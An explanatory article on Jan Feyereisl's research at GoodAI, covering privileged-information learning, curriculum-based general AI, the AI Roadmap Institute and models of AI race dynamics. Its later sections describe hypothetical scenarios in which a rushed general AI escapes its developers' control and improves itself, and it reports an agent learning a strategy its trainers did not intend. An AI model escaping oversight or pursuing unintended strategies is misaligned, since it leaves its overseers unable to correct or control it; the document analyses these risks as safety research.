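# Jan Feyereisl on AI race dynamics and roadmapping at GoodAI

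## Jan Feyereisl's research before and at GoodAI, 2009 to 2019

Jan Feyereisl is a machine-learning researcher who worked at GoodAI, a company in Prague that set out to build general AI, meaning a system able to do most tasks at least as well as most humans. He was also executive director of the AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI founded to collect and compare plans for reaching that goal. The institute later worked on the problem of an AI race, in which developers may neglect safety in order to be first. Almost all of this was group work, and it came out of a company with a definite view of how machines should learn. Feyereisl's own academic papers had dealt for years with the related question of what a learner gains from a teacher.

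Marek Rosa, founder of the game studio Keen Software House, funded GoodAI with $10 million earned from games such as Space Engineers. According to Rosa (2016), *GoodAI One Year Later*, it began as a project inside the studio in January 2014 and was publicly announced in July 2015. By August 2016 the team had 30 researchers. Its mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe, though the company would soon offer money for ideas on avoiding an AI race. The encyclopedia article *Marek Rosa*, whose text dates from August 2020 or later, gives the same mission with the word "safe" added.

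Rosa announced the AI Roadmap Institute in January 2017, according to *Marek Rosa*, and a month later launched the General AI Challenge, a series of prize contests with a $5 million fund. The first round was for agents that learn gradually, and the second, which opened in January 2018, was for ideas on how to avoid an AI race.

### Learning with a teacher's help, 2009 to 2014

Feyereisl worked with Uwe Aickelin at the University of Nottingham on algorithms modelled on the immune system. His author page on Rankless, a citation aggregator, lists 13 papers, including five on that subject and two on adverse drug reactions.

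The basic tool was the self-organising map, a grid of nodes that each hold a list of numbers. For every input x, the algorithm finds the node whose list is closest to x. It then moves that node and its neighbours a little towards the input by changing each list m to m + h(x − m), where h shrinks with distance from the closest node on the grid. After many inputs, similar data sit close together on the grid. The method needs no labelled data, but for that reason the map shows clusters without identifying what they are.

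*Artificial Immune Tissue using Self-Organizing Networks* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2009) proposed such a map as a computer's first layer of defence. The map would sort the system's behaviour and pass on only the unusual parts. The design borrowed from Toll-like receptors, sensors on immune cells that react to chemicals typical of microbes. The body inherits these sensors rather than learning them, so the software equivalent was a list of features that an expert already knows to be suspicious. The two-page paper described a design and included no experiment.

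A year later, *STORM* (Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2010) presented a working version. It recorded eight measures of running Windows programs, such as processor time and input-output operations, and fed them to the map. It also searched the names of the Windows functions each program imports for terms tied to networking, such as Http or Dns. When a program's data was mapped to a node, the node stored any matches for that program. With only the editor Notepad and the chat program MSN Live Messenger running, nodes with a match averaged almost 99% of the networking activity and nodes without one averaged less than 1%. With 33 programs, the gap narrowed to 32% against 18%, partly because the network measure covered the whole machine and partly because some programs do their networking without the Windows functions.

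In that paper they already pointed to a related idea from Vladimir Vapnik, who is known for the support vector machine, a standard method for classifying data. Vapnik first called the idea "master-class learning" and later "learning using privileged information". The learner gets extra data in training that it will not have afterwards. Feyereisl and Aickelin (2013), in *Privileged Information for Data Clustering*, explain it with biopsy images. During training, a computer can use pathologists' reports on the images to help it learn a rule for telling cancerous from healthy tissue. Afterwards it must apply that rule using the pixels alone.

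Vapnik's method needs labelled examples, but Feyereisl and Aickelin tried the idea on clustering, without labels. They built a symmetrical set of points whose true division was asymmetrical, and K-means, a common clustering method, mostly divided it wrongly. Adding the extra data as more columns helps only if its values are far enough apart to have an effect alongside all the other columns, so they handled the original and extra data separately. This made K-means more stable and identified the best division. Another method, P-Dot, improved the clustering of digit images. The artificial test favoured their approach, because its extra data came from a "perfect" expert and separated the classes exactly.

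Feyereisl then applied the idea to computer vision at POSTECH, a university in Pohang, South Korea. In *Object Localization based on Structural SVM using Privileged Information* (2014), Feyereisl, Suha Kwak, Jeany Son and Bohyung Han trained a program to draw a box around the bird in a photograph. The standard method scores every possible box and learns weights that put the true box ahead of each wrong one, by a margin that grows with the wrong box's error. Feyereisl and colleagues trained two scorers together. One used ordinary image features, and the other used the bird's outline and a list of 312 attributes, both marked by human annotators. When the ordinary scorer's error, Δ, exceeds the better-informed scorer's error, Δ*, training adds a penalty of Δ − Δ*. At test time the program uses only the ordinary scorer.

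The table shows the percentage of test birds found. A bird counts as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than half.

| Training images | 14 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 25.9 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| With privileged information | 32.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Gain in points | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The method helps at every training set size, but it helps less as the number of examples grows. Feyereisl and colleagues drew the same conclusion and recommended it for cases with few training images or costly annotation. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, found the method effective and a fairly direct generalization of the existing approach. *Enhancing Object Detection with Privileged Information* (2026) cites the paper.

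### The 2016 framework

By November 2016 Feyereisl was at GoodAI and had written the document that set out the company's principles with its founder. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) treat intelligence as a tool for search. They see most solvable problems as searches through a space of candidate solutions, in which an intelligent agent finds good ones quickly and with few resources.

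Skills make this possible. A skill is any assumption about a problem that narrows the search or steers it in a promising direction. Detecting an edge in an image is a skill, and so is using language. Programmers build in a few general skills and the system learns the rest. The definition is so broad (Rosa and Feyereisl list "heuristic", "behavior", "algorithm" and "trick" among the synonyms) that it is hard to think of anything useful an agent does that wouldn't count. This makes it useful as a common vocabulary but weak as a theory, because almost no observation could contradict it.

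Rosa and Feyereisl argue more specifically that an agent should acquire skills through gradual and guided learning. In gradual learning, the agent builds new skills on old ones, so that each makes the next easier to acquire. In guided learning, a teacher chooses the order. Rosa and Feyereisl illustrate both with a newborn who has to get to an airport. The space of possible movements and situations is so large that she would almost never succeed by trial and error. If her parents first teach her to crawl, then to walk and open doors, she can work out the trip with a short search among things she can already do. Her parents can teach her these skills without knowing that she will later want to fly.

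Suppose a task requires twelve correct choices in a row, with ten options each. A blind search has to cover 10¹² possible sequences. If a teacher can split the task into four stages of three choices and confirm each stage separately, the learner has to try at most 4 × 10³. This saving depends entirely on the teacher knowing where to split the task.

Rosa and Feyereisl draw on the earlier research when they claim that a teacher should show the system what to learn and in which order. They cite Vapnik's 2015 paper on privileged information, along with work by Yoshua Bengio and others on curricula for neural networks. Privileged information and guided learning are related because both assume a teacher who knows more than the finished system will have available. They differ in that privileged information adds something to each example, while guided learning arranges the examples.

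GoodAI planned to teach AI in a "School for AI", a simulated toy world with simplified physics. The lessons would follow an ordered list of skills that the company called its roadmap.

Rosa and Feyereisl acknowledged that designing a curriculum and supervising the pupil might take more labour than anyone could supply. They also had no proof that the system would keep working as expected once the teacher stopped giving rewards, and wrote that it might "descend into chaos". They described the whole document as early and informal, and still had to sharpen the definitions and add the mathematics.

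### The safety argument

Rosa and Feyereisl also argue briefly in the framework that gradual learning is safer. A teacher who builds up general skills step by step has better control over what the system knows. When a user later sets a goal, the system will probably use skills it already has, because reusing a skill is much easier than finding a new one. For example, a child who wants to get to the airport will walk and open doors rather than invent flying. So the chance of an unwanted or harmful strategy "could be reduced", compared with training a system from the start on one objective. Here they cite Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, agents that choose a fairly good option instead of searching for the best one.

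The argument has some merit. An agent that mostly recombines familiar behaviour is easier to predict than one that optimises from nothing, and a teacher can inspect skills such as walking and door-opening one at a time. But the argument depends entirely on the difficulty of searching for something new, which the rest of the framework aims to reduce. Rosa and Feyereisl expect exploration to improve with every skill the system gains, and expect the system eventually to improve itself past human level. A strategy it cannot find early on may be easy for it to find later. The protection therefore weakens as the system becomes more capable and the need for protection grows.

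Harmless skills can also combine to produce harm. A child who can walk and open doors can get out of the house and onto a road. The teacher controls which skills the learner has, but the danger often comes from how the learner combines them to reach a goal, and the argument doesn't cover that.

Rosa and Feyereisl name a drawback in their own critique, under the heading of development bias. The habit that keeps bad inventions away can also block good ones. Flying might be the better way to reach the airport, for example, but a child who always walks will never find out. A developer who wants the best possible performance, or who is in a hurry, therefore has a reason to loosen the habit.

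Rosa and Feyereisl offer no experiment to test this. Researchers could train one agent through a curriculum and another on a single objective, give both the same new goal with a damaging shortcut available, and count how often each takes the shortcut. Without such a test, the argument gives a plausible reason to expect some benefit from a weak system, but little reason to expect any from a strong one.

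### The Gradual Learning round, 2017

GoodAI invited the public to test whether machines could learn gradually at all. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up. At every step the environment sends the agent one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sends one byte back. The agent receives nothing else, so it is not told which task it is working on or when one task ends and another begins.

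The harder exercises, or mini-tasks, came from an existing set called CommAI-mini and mostly required the agent to judge whether a string of characters fits a simple grammar. These are easy for an educated person but, in the organisers' words, "tremendously complex" for an agent that starts with no assumptions and rarely gets a reward. GoodAI therefore added micro-tasks, which teach the component skills one by one. The judges used a hidden curriculum with different tasks to keep entrants from programming in the answers. The winner would be the agent that finished it in the fewest steps, within 24 hours.

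Feyereisl and colleagues also defined gradual learning in measurable terms. An agent shows gradual learning if, after learning two earlier tasks, it solves a third in fewer steps than the same agent starting fresh. It must also still solve the earlier tasks about as quickly as before, up to a constant factor, because neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. They concede that needing fewer steps is evidence of gradual learning, not proof.

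A curriculum is supposed to rise in difficulty, so they needed a way to measure difficulty. They used computational mechanics, a branch of physics that measures how much structure a process contains. Two histories of a process are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for what comes next, and each group of equivalent histories is one "causal state". The statistical complexity is the entropy of these states, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of time the process spends in each. This is roughly the number of bits one has to remember to predict the process as well as possible. A fair coin has a complexity of zero, since its past tosses don't help predict the next one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally frequent states and a complexity of one bit.

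A task involves the agent's actions as well as the environment's output, so Feyereisl and colleagues used an extended version, the ε-transducer, which takes inputs into account. It would let a designer check whether tasks are in order of increasing complexity, and compare the diagrams of two tasks to see how much structure they share. They drew up preliminary models for several tasks but left the explicit calculation of complexity for future work, so the order of the 2017 curriculum rested on the designers' judgement.

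More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, according to Rosa (2017) in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. GoodAI received 13 submissions, all of which competed for the best idea. The eight that included a working agent also competed on performance. No agent completed the evaluation curriculum, and the jury named no winner in either category. It split the $7,000 second prize for ideas among four finalists. GoodAI's *Round results* lists them as the former astronaut Dan Barry, the software engineer Andrés del Campo Novales, the physicist Andreas Ipp and the computer scientist Susumu Katayama.

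It is difficult to conclude much from the failure, because eight agents are a small sample and some were built in evenings and at weekends. The problem could have been hard, or the curriculum could have been badly graded. The missing complexity figures might have helped to show which.

### Badger, 2019

GoodAI next shifted its effort from writing curricula to finding a learner that could adapt by itself. Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, named the design after the honey badger, whose persistence they admired. Feyereisl is the last of the nine authors. The report, from December 2019, is the latest dated record of him at GoodAI. An undated GoodAI staff page lists him as executive director of the institute and senior research scientist.

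A Badger agent consists of many small units called experts. All of them run the same policy, for instance a neural network with identical weights, but each has its own memory. Training happens in two loops:

1. In the outer loop, the developers run the agent on many different tasks and adjust the shared weights so that it adapts quickly to new ones.
2. The weights are then final. In the inner loop, which corresponds to the agent's lifetime, the experts receive data, exchange messages and update their memories. Whatever the agent now learns sits in those memories and messages.

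The experts share one policy, a network deliberately kept too small to hold the solutions to all tasks. The outer loop should therefore have to find something more general, a way for experts to work out a solution together. Sharing a policy also makes the system easy to expand, because adding an expert only means copying one. The drawback is that identical experts with identical inputs behave identically, so Rosa and colleagues made them differ through such means as random starting memories and separate identifiers.

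Their main experiment was a guessing game in which three experts together had to find three hidden numbers. Only one expert received the error signal, so it had to pass the information on to the others. When training rewarded only the final guess, at step 20, the agent learnt to swing back and forth and land on the target at that step, but when training rewarded speed, it went straight to the target and stayed there. In another version, an agent trained on three to six numbers still did better than chance on ten.

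The hot/cold result takes up only a single sentence, without figures, but it is the most suggestive one. Rosa and colleagues tried to teach an agent merely to repeat its input, while also giving it a signal of whether it was getting warmer or colder. Instead of copying, the agent learnt to use the signal to close in on the answer, a strategy that works on a whole family of problems where copying would not. They present this as a sign of generality, but it also shows training producing a different behaviour from the one the trainers had in mind. The hope in the 2016 safety argument was to make such surprises rarer. This one does not refute the argument, because it was harmless and the agent had no stock of taught skills to fall back on.

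Rosa and colleagues claimed little for these prototypes. The tasks were toy problems, the largest agents had about 100 experts, and the policies were probably still specific to the tasks they were trained on. The outer loop could multiply the computation required by 100 to 1,000. They listed "evidence of gradual learning", the framework's aim three years earlier, among the things they still had to show.

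By 2026, developers were building the leading systems by training one very large network on enormous, mostly unordered collections of text and other data, then shaping it with feedback and harder exercises. Rosa and colleagues had considered a single large network in 2019, but suspected that waiting for Badger's kind of flexibility to emerge in it might cost even more than their own plan. Developers paid for the computation, and their networks gained broad ability without a teacher listing skills from crawling upwards. Hand-made curricula did not produce the leading systems. The bird photographs of 2014 may offer a hint about why, since the teacher's help added 6.7 points with 14 images but only 1.9 with a thousand. Badger's inner loop has held up better, since large models also learn new tasks from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed.

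## Roadmaps to general AI and the AI Roadmap Institute, 2016 to 2018

GoodAI planned to teach a machine skill by skill, and its roadmap set out which skills to teach and in which order. Feyereisl is third among the roadmap's seven named authors. On 3 November, Rosa (2016) released it alongside GoodAI's framework in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* and asked for comments.

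### GoodAI's own roadmap

The roadmap's architecture part covers skills that programmers build in, and its curriculum part covers skills the system learns. A separate safety part covers the years before and after general AI arrives, including the effects on the economy and society. Rosa and Feyereisl describe the first two parts as partially ordered lists, meaning that some skills have to come before others but not every pair has a fixed order. For example, an agent might need to recognise shapes before it can read, but could learn to add before or after that. They took the order from Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, and noted that other hierarchies might help too.

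To turn the list into research, they start from tasks that the agent can't yet do. Each task gives researchers a problem they can solve in three ways. They can change the architecture so that the agent does the task without learning, change it so that the agent can learn the task, or change the curriculum. For an agent that gets lost in a maze, this could mean programming in a routine for drawing maps, adding a memory in which the agent can learn to keep a map, or letting it practise in smaller mazes first.

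The solution should also build on skills the agent already has. Rosa and Feyereisl therefore count chess and checkers as open problems, although computers had long beaten the best human players at both. A program that plays only chess does not use skills from earlier tasks or learn any that help with the next one.

They divide development into five stages:

- **Stage 0:** Nobody has written any code.
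- **Stage 1:** The system has a few general built-in skills, such as the capacity to learn gradually, but has learnt nothing.
- **Stage 2:** A teacher corrects the system with an error signal until it has simple general skills, including a simple language. It explores little on its own.
- **Stage 3:** The teacher now gives most feedback in language. The system learns complex and specialised skills, and learns how to explore.
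- **Stage 4:** The system has become a general AI. It keeps learning when it has no work to do, and eventually improves itself past human level.

Specific facts come late in this plan. At stage 2, for example, the system doesn't need to know the capital of the Czech Republic. Large language models learnt such facts and grammar in the same training, and developers taught them to carry out long tasks only afterwards. The stages therefore work better as a plan for GoodAI's own agent than as a scale for measuring other developers' agents.

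### The plan for an institute

*Consolidating the Search for General AI*, by Rosa and Feyereisl, presented the AI Roadmap Institute at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Barcelona in December 2016. They thought researchers were too narrowly specialised to consider the field as a whole. The institute would collect the roadmaps that different groups had published and translate them into common terms that didn't presuppose any architecture, so that groups with different vocabularies could understand each other. Its staff would then compare the roadmaps to find where they branch or meet and which stages still need research. Other groups could then work on those gaps.

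The main product was to be a summary that non-specialists could read. In a conference abstract, Rosa promised a single, constantly updated visual summary that would cover safety as well as technical research. GoodAI lists five outside collaborators and advisors, including Brenden Lake of New York University and José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, who studies how to measure intelligence.

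### School for AI and CommAI-env

As a sample of the institute's future work, Rosa and Feyereisl compared two environments for training general AI. One was their own product, GoodAI's School for AI. The other was CommAI-env, which came out of a roadmap by Facebook's AI researchers. That roadmap, *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), describes a "kindergarten" for machines, where a scripted teacher sets tasks in simple language. The learner explores a small world by giving orders and asking questions, as in an old text adventure game.

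Both environments start with tasks that are very simple for people and build up from there, but the agent sees a visual world in the School for AI and only receives messages in CommAI-env. Rosa and Feyereisl conclude that the School for AI more directly supports grounding language, which means tying words to what they refer to. An agent that has seen red blocks can connect the word "red" to a colour, while an agent with only text can just learn how people use the word alongside other words.

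They add that the two environments are complementary, because nobody had settled how much grounding a machine needs. A month earlier, in the framework, they had called Facebook's environment "significantly more limited". Models trained on text alone have since become fluent, so useful language needs less sensory grounding than many people expected.

Mikolov and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They admitted that a focus on language might hold back skills that people gain by observing the world. If so, they could send images to the learner as streams of bits, through the same channel as the text. This would require new tasks but no change to the design.

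Rosa and Feyereisl also compare the environments on task difficulty. A curriculum designer must be able to tell which of two tasks is harder. They suspect this is easier in a visual world, where the patterns to recognise progress naturally from simple to complex. An agent with a history in a physical world will also have learnt word meanings that reflect that world. An agent with only text could represent things in many more ways, so a designer has less basis for guessing what it will find hard.

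Mikolov and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse, that starting from natural input such as video would make it much harder to set related tasks in a controlled way and to define success. Rosa and Feyereisl didn't discuss this argument. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet addressed the difficulty of tasks in CommAI-env.

Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) gave a partial answer a month later in *CommAI*, where they thank Feyereisl and Rosa for feedback. They arranged a set of text tasks by classes from formal language theory, which sorts patterns by what a machine needs to recognise them. In the easiest tasks, the learner checks that a string contains only permitted pieces. For example, it needs only a table of those pieces to check that ABAB fits the description "AB or CD". In the next set, every listed piece must also occur, so to check a string against "HL and RM and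 BT", the learner also needs a record of which pieces it has already met. Later tasks add negation, and within each set longer pieces take more memory.

This gives text tasks a clearer order than Rosa and Feyereisl offered for the visual world. But it ranks only the patterns, and a learner also has to work out what "and" or "verify" means, which may take much longer than checking the string. GoodAI later used these tasks in the first round of its General AI Challenge. That round had no visual world and used the kind of environment that Rosa and Feyereisl had criticised.

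### The search for common terms

These two projects were relatively easy to compare, since both train an agent in a simulated world. Other roadmaps contain different kinds of items. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI), discuss Facebook's roadmap along with two other proposals. One, by Lake and colleagues, lists ingredients of human-like thought, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, but doesn't put them in order. The other, from a 2009 workshop, places seven test scenarios, from learning video games to doing ordinary human jobs, on a grid of cognitive development. It isn't obvious how to compare ingredients, training exercises and jobs on the same scale.

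Rosa and Feyereisl used the skill, a concept from their own framework, as their unit of comparison. They defined a skill so broadly that almost any roadmap can be written as a list of skills, so a match between two lists may mean very little. The term also isn't neutral, because theirs is one of the competing frameworks and the term implies that a machine builds new abilities on earlier ones. They could reply that they offered this representation only as an illustration and that finding the best one was the institute's job, but that left the hardest step of the method still to be done.

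A roadmap also depends on its author. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the 13 experts at the 2009 workshop agreed on little and tended to recommend roadmaps that matched their own research. The organisers ended up comparing human-level AI to a mountain with many routes up, where the easiest is hard to identify. An institute that maps all the routes is a reasonable response, but GoodAI was following one of them itself, and both points in the sample comparison favoured its own system.

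Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that by 2019 AI had arguably covered more than half of the 2009 map, mostly through game-playing programs and language models. They warned against treating this as a realistic measure of progress towards human-level AI, because separate programs can each reach milestones without any of them being general.

GoodAI's requirement that each skill build on earlier ones guards against this, but Rosa and Feyereisl describe a drawback in their own critique. An outside researcher who wants to solve one of GoodAI's open problems might first need a copy of GoodAI's current agent, because the solution has to build on what that agent has learnt. Other groups might then be unable to combine the solution with their own systems. The requirement makes the milestones more meaningful but hinders GoodAI's purpose in publishing the roadmap, which was to share them.

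Rosa and Feyereisl also ask what happens if agents with different structures discover skills in different orders. In that case, no single ordered list would fit them all, and a machine could skip half the skills on the roadmap and still reach general AI.

### Measuring abilities instead

Researchers can avoid the question of order by measuring what systems can do. Hernández-Orallo (2016) reviewed the usual practice of testing AI on specific tasks and argued for measuring abilities instead. A program can do well on one task because of huge amounts of data or built-in tricks, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on another.

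Feyereisl joined Hernández-Orallo and 14 others in a much larger version of this project. *Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2018) proposed an atlas of humans, other animals, AI systems, and combinations such as people with digital assistants. The atlas would need an inventory of these systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests, and a repository of results. Users could then map the data along dimensions they chose.

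Bhatnagar and colleagues found that existing maps of minds with wider coverage had less evidence behind them. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had plotted a wide range of minds by human-likeness and consciousness, but he placed them by judgement. Another chart used test results for physical and social skills, but covered only children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Bhatnagar's group wanted a chart with the range of Shanahan's, but based on measurements.

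They object to the common practice of giving AI results as a percentage of human performance. Humans then always score 100%, so the results are useful for comparing AI systems with each other but not with humans. They call this a "Ptolemaic model", after the astronomer who put the Earth at the centre. The alternatives they collect include star plots, which give each ability its own axis, and trajectories, which trace how a system's abilities change. For example, a trajectory can plot people's numeric ability against their inductive reasoning as they age.

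Because users would choose the atlas's dimensions, nobody would have to accept one group's vocabulary. But someone would still have to design tests whose results mean the same thing for a crow, a child and a computer program, and Bhatnagar and colleagues note that few tests work across species, let alone across AI systems. They surveyed potential users, who were mostly positive, but did not treat this as validation. They planned to find an application feasible in the short term and build the atlas from there.

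*Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a later OECD chapter by Hernández-Orallo, proposes 14 abilities that a system may have separately from one another. Together they give a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses, without specifying which ability should come first. Such a profile suits the models of 2026, which outperform experts at some tasks and make elementary mistakes in others. But a developer can't tell from it what to build next, which is what GoodAI's roadmap was meant to show.

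Some people still keep lists of milestones, such as *Road to AGI*, a collaborative list on a personal website. Its maintainer ticked off three milestones in November 2022 and eleven in November 2026. In August 2026 the maintainer also moved some items so that difficulty would rise within each group. Ordering milestones by difficulty is still a matter of judgement, as it was for GoodAI. There is also no agreed goal, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes continuing disputes over what AGI is and over the concepts of intelligence and generality.

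### What the institute produced

Rosa and Feyereisl planned to publish a first comparison of roadmaps in early 2017. GoodAI's *Events* page lists five events between December 2016 and May 2017, including a workshop in Prague in April to introduce the institute's "first outcomes". GoodAI's *Proposals* page lists three texts, but not the planned comparison. The three are a guest post by Hernández-Orallo (2017), *Back to the core of intelligence … to really move to the future*, a report from a workshop on avoiding an AI race, and GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which sets out three hypothetical scenarios. Separately, Andersson's *Unsolved Problems in AI* (2017) surveyed open problems in line with the institute's aims.

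The technical side of the project seems to have had little influence. Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of only two roadmaps to human-level AI in 2019 and mentioned neither GoodAI's nor the institute. They also wrote that nobody had yet drawn the possible paths as a network, which is close to what the institute set out to do. One paper's omission is weak evidence, but they were looking for this kind of work. GoodAI later replaced the list of skills with a roadmap for 2021/22, organised around four research areas, including learning to learn.

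By the spring of 2017, the institute had turned its attention to AI races. Its session at a Berlin conference on 10 May was titled "How to get to general AI fast?" On 28 May, it held a workshop in Prague on how to avoid an AI race.

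## How to avoid a race to general AI: the 2017 workshop and its roadmaps

The text from the Prague workshop builds on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how much safety a team will give up to build a powerful AI first.

### The 2013 model

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

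Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by going below s − 0.3, so its expected payoff from winning is a little less than s − 0.3. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s × (1 − 0.6), or 0.4s. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the rival gains nothing by overtaking, where s − 0.3 = 0.4s. This gives s = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The rival would have to drop below 0.2 to win, so it lets the leader win, with a 50% chance of disaster.

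The leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.6, safety is 1/6 and the chance of disaster is 83%.

The danger also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. For an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
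|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that has one rival and doesn't know how strong either team is expects to win half the time without cutting corners, and cutting them would put those wins at risk. With four rivals, it expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose. Information adds to the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners.

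However, extra teams make the race safer if skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

The result about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is then usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees winning.

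### The Prague workshop

The AI Roadmap Institute held its workshop at GoodAI's office at the end of May 2017. Six people took part: Feyereisl, three others from GoodAI, Martin Holec of Masaryk University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whom Armstrong and colleagues had thanked for discussing their model. All six signed the resulting text, *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017). Their names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show what Feyereisl contributed. GoodAI announced the text on 6 September and posted it in full on its blog in November.

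Afanasjeva and colleagues expected the first general AI to improve exponentially, which would make it hard for anyone else to catch up. Developers who believed this might stop prioritizing slow safety work and break agreements. The group proposed mapping possible futures and comparing them to find ways to prevent that. These roadmaps dealt with states of the world, unlike the institute's earlier ones, which covered the skills a machine must gain.

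The roadmaps take two forms. The first is a timeline, read from top to bottom, that links one state of affairs to the next. Each state is surrounded by the actors, actions and risk factors that influence it most. The second is a graph in which every node is a state and every link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. Green, orange and red mark good, middling and bad outcomes. The example timeline covers the years before general AI. The workshop participants mainly discussed this period because they wanted to prevent a race rather than deal with its results. The example graph, which GoodAI drew before the workshop, starts when a first company succeeds.

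The graph is more useful for deciding what to do, since it shows who makes the choice at each fork. But it has no probabilities or payoffs, so a reader can't tell how likely a branch is or why an actor would take it. The 2013 model has payoffs but covers only one decision. The two could have been used together. For example, the size of a company's lead and its hostility to its rivals would help predict its choice at the fork where it decides whether to launch an untested system.

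### The imaginary company C1

In September 2018 GoodAI expanded the graph into a larger roadmap, without naming authors. It follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios.

In the first, C1 builds general AI while others are still racing. C1 becomes anxious, launches the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the system improves itself too quickly for its developers to keep up, the outcome depends on the system's goals. The outcome could be doomsday, or a coexistence in which some people merge with the AI and others miss out. If the system improves more slowly, the disruption pushes the affected groups to form a safety consortium with C1. Together they regain control and can rebuild the system openly.

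In the second scenario, developers see general AI mainly as a source of economic power and social influence. They keep most research private but work hard on safety. Some may begin to cooperate on minor safety questions and eventually create "United AI", a global organisation modelled on the United Nations, to work together on algorithms and safety. Otherwise they continue in secret. Several companies may then get general AI at about the same time because it leaks, its creators give it to others, or they finish developing it close together. These companies could fight for absolute control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 alone has general AI, it could conquer the world, share the benefits, keep them for itself, or leave Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

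The third scenario is a gradual transition from narrow AI, which handles particular tasks, to general AI. Power shifts slowly, and governments have time to support people who lose their jobs. Developers form a consortium for the safety of narrow AI, where they learn to trust each other before general AI arrives. GoodAI, which works only on general AI, notes that companies with that focus might be left out.

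GoodAI concludes that collaboration is one of the keys to avoiding the worst outcomes, and that finding the right incentives for it remains one of the biggest challenges. The roadmap is weak evidence for the benefits of collaboration, because GoodAI decided where each path leads. Simulation games, in which players make choices as events unfold, are a somewhat better test. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that good outcomes almost always required coordination between companies or nations with strong incentives to compete. Theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, while GoodAI's roadmap mentions a leak only in passing. The games' results still depend on the rules and on what the players believe about AI.

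### Near and distant goals

A roadmap also depends on when its makers expect general AI. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities instead of choosing a date. As an example, they asked what a roadmap should look like if there is a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. On those odds, a plan that relies on having more than 15 years has a one in four chance of failing, but nobody could keep up emergency measures for centuries.

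Afanasjeva and colleagues also worried about false alarms. If developers keep announcing general AI and it doesn't come, safety researchers and investors may stop believing them. People may then underestimate the danger from a rogue developer when general AI is close. They therefore recommended joint work on problems that matter on any timescale, such as bias and the difficulty of interpreting what an AI system does. This is good advice, since developers can do such work together without agreeing on when general AI will arrive, but it doesn't help with dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

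An alarm can also do harm if people believe it. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) warn that advertising general AI as imminent might speed up the race and reduce precautions. Their evidence that a race had begun includes the institute's report on its later workshop in Tokyo.

In their model, two players develop an AI over many rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, but a player who always uses it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, players tend to copy whichever strategy brings the largest gains.

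When the goal is near, the prize matters most. Measured as prize per round, two safe players get ½ each, while two unsafe players finish sooner and get s/2 each if they avoid a setback. Safety is therefore better for both when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth s, and the safe player gets nothing. If each kind of opponent is equally common, safe behaviour spreads only when ½ > (s + s/2)(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

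If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, safe development would be better for everyone, but players drift into unsafe development. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94% because one reckless team can take the prize from all the others.

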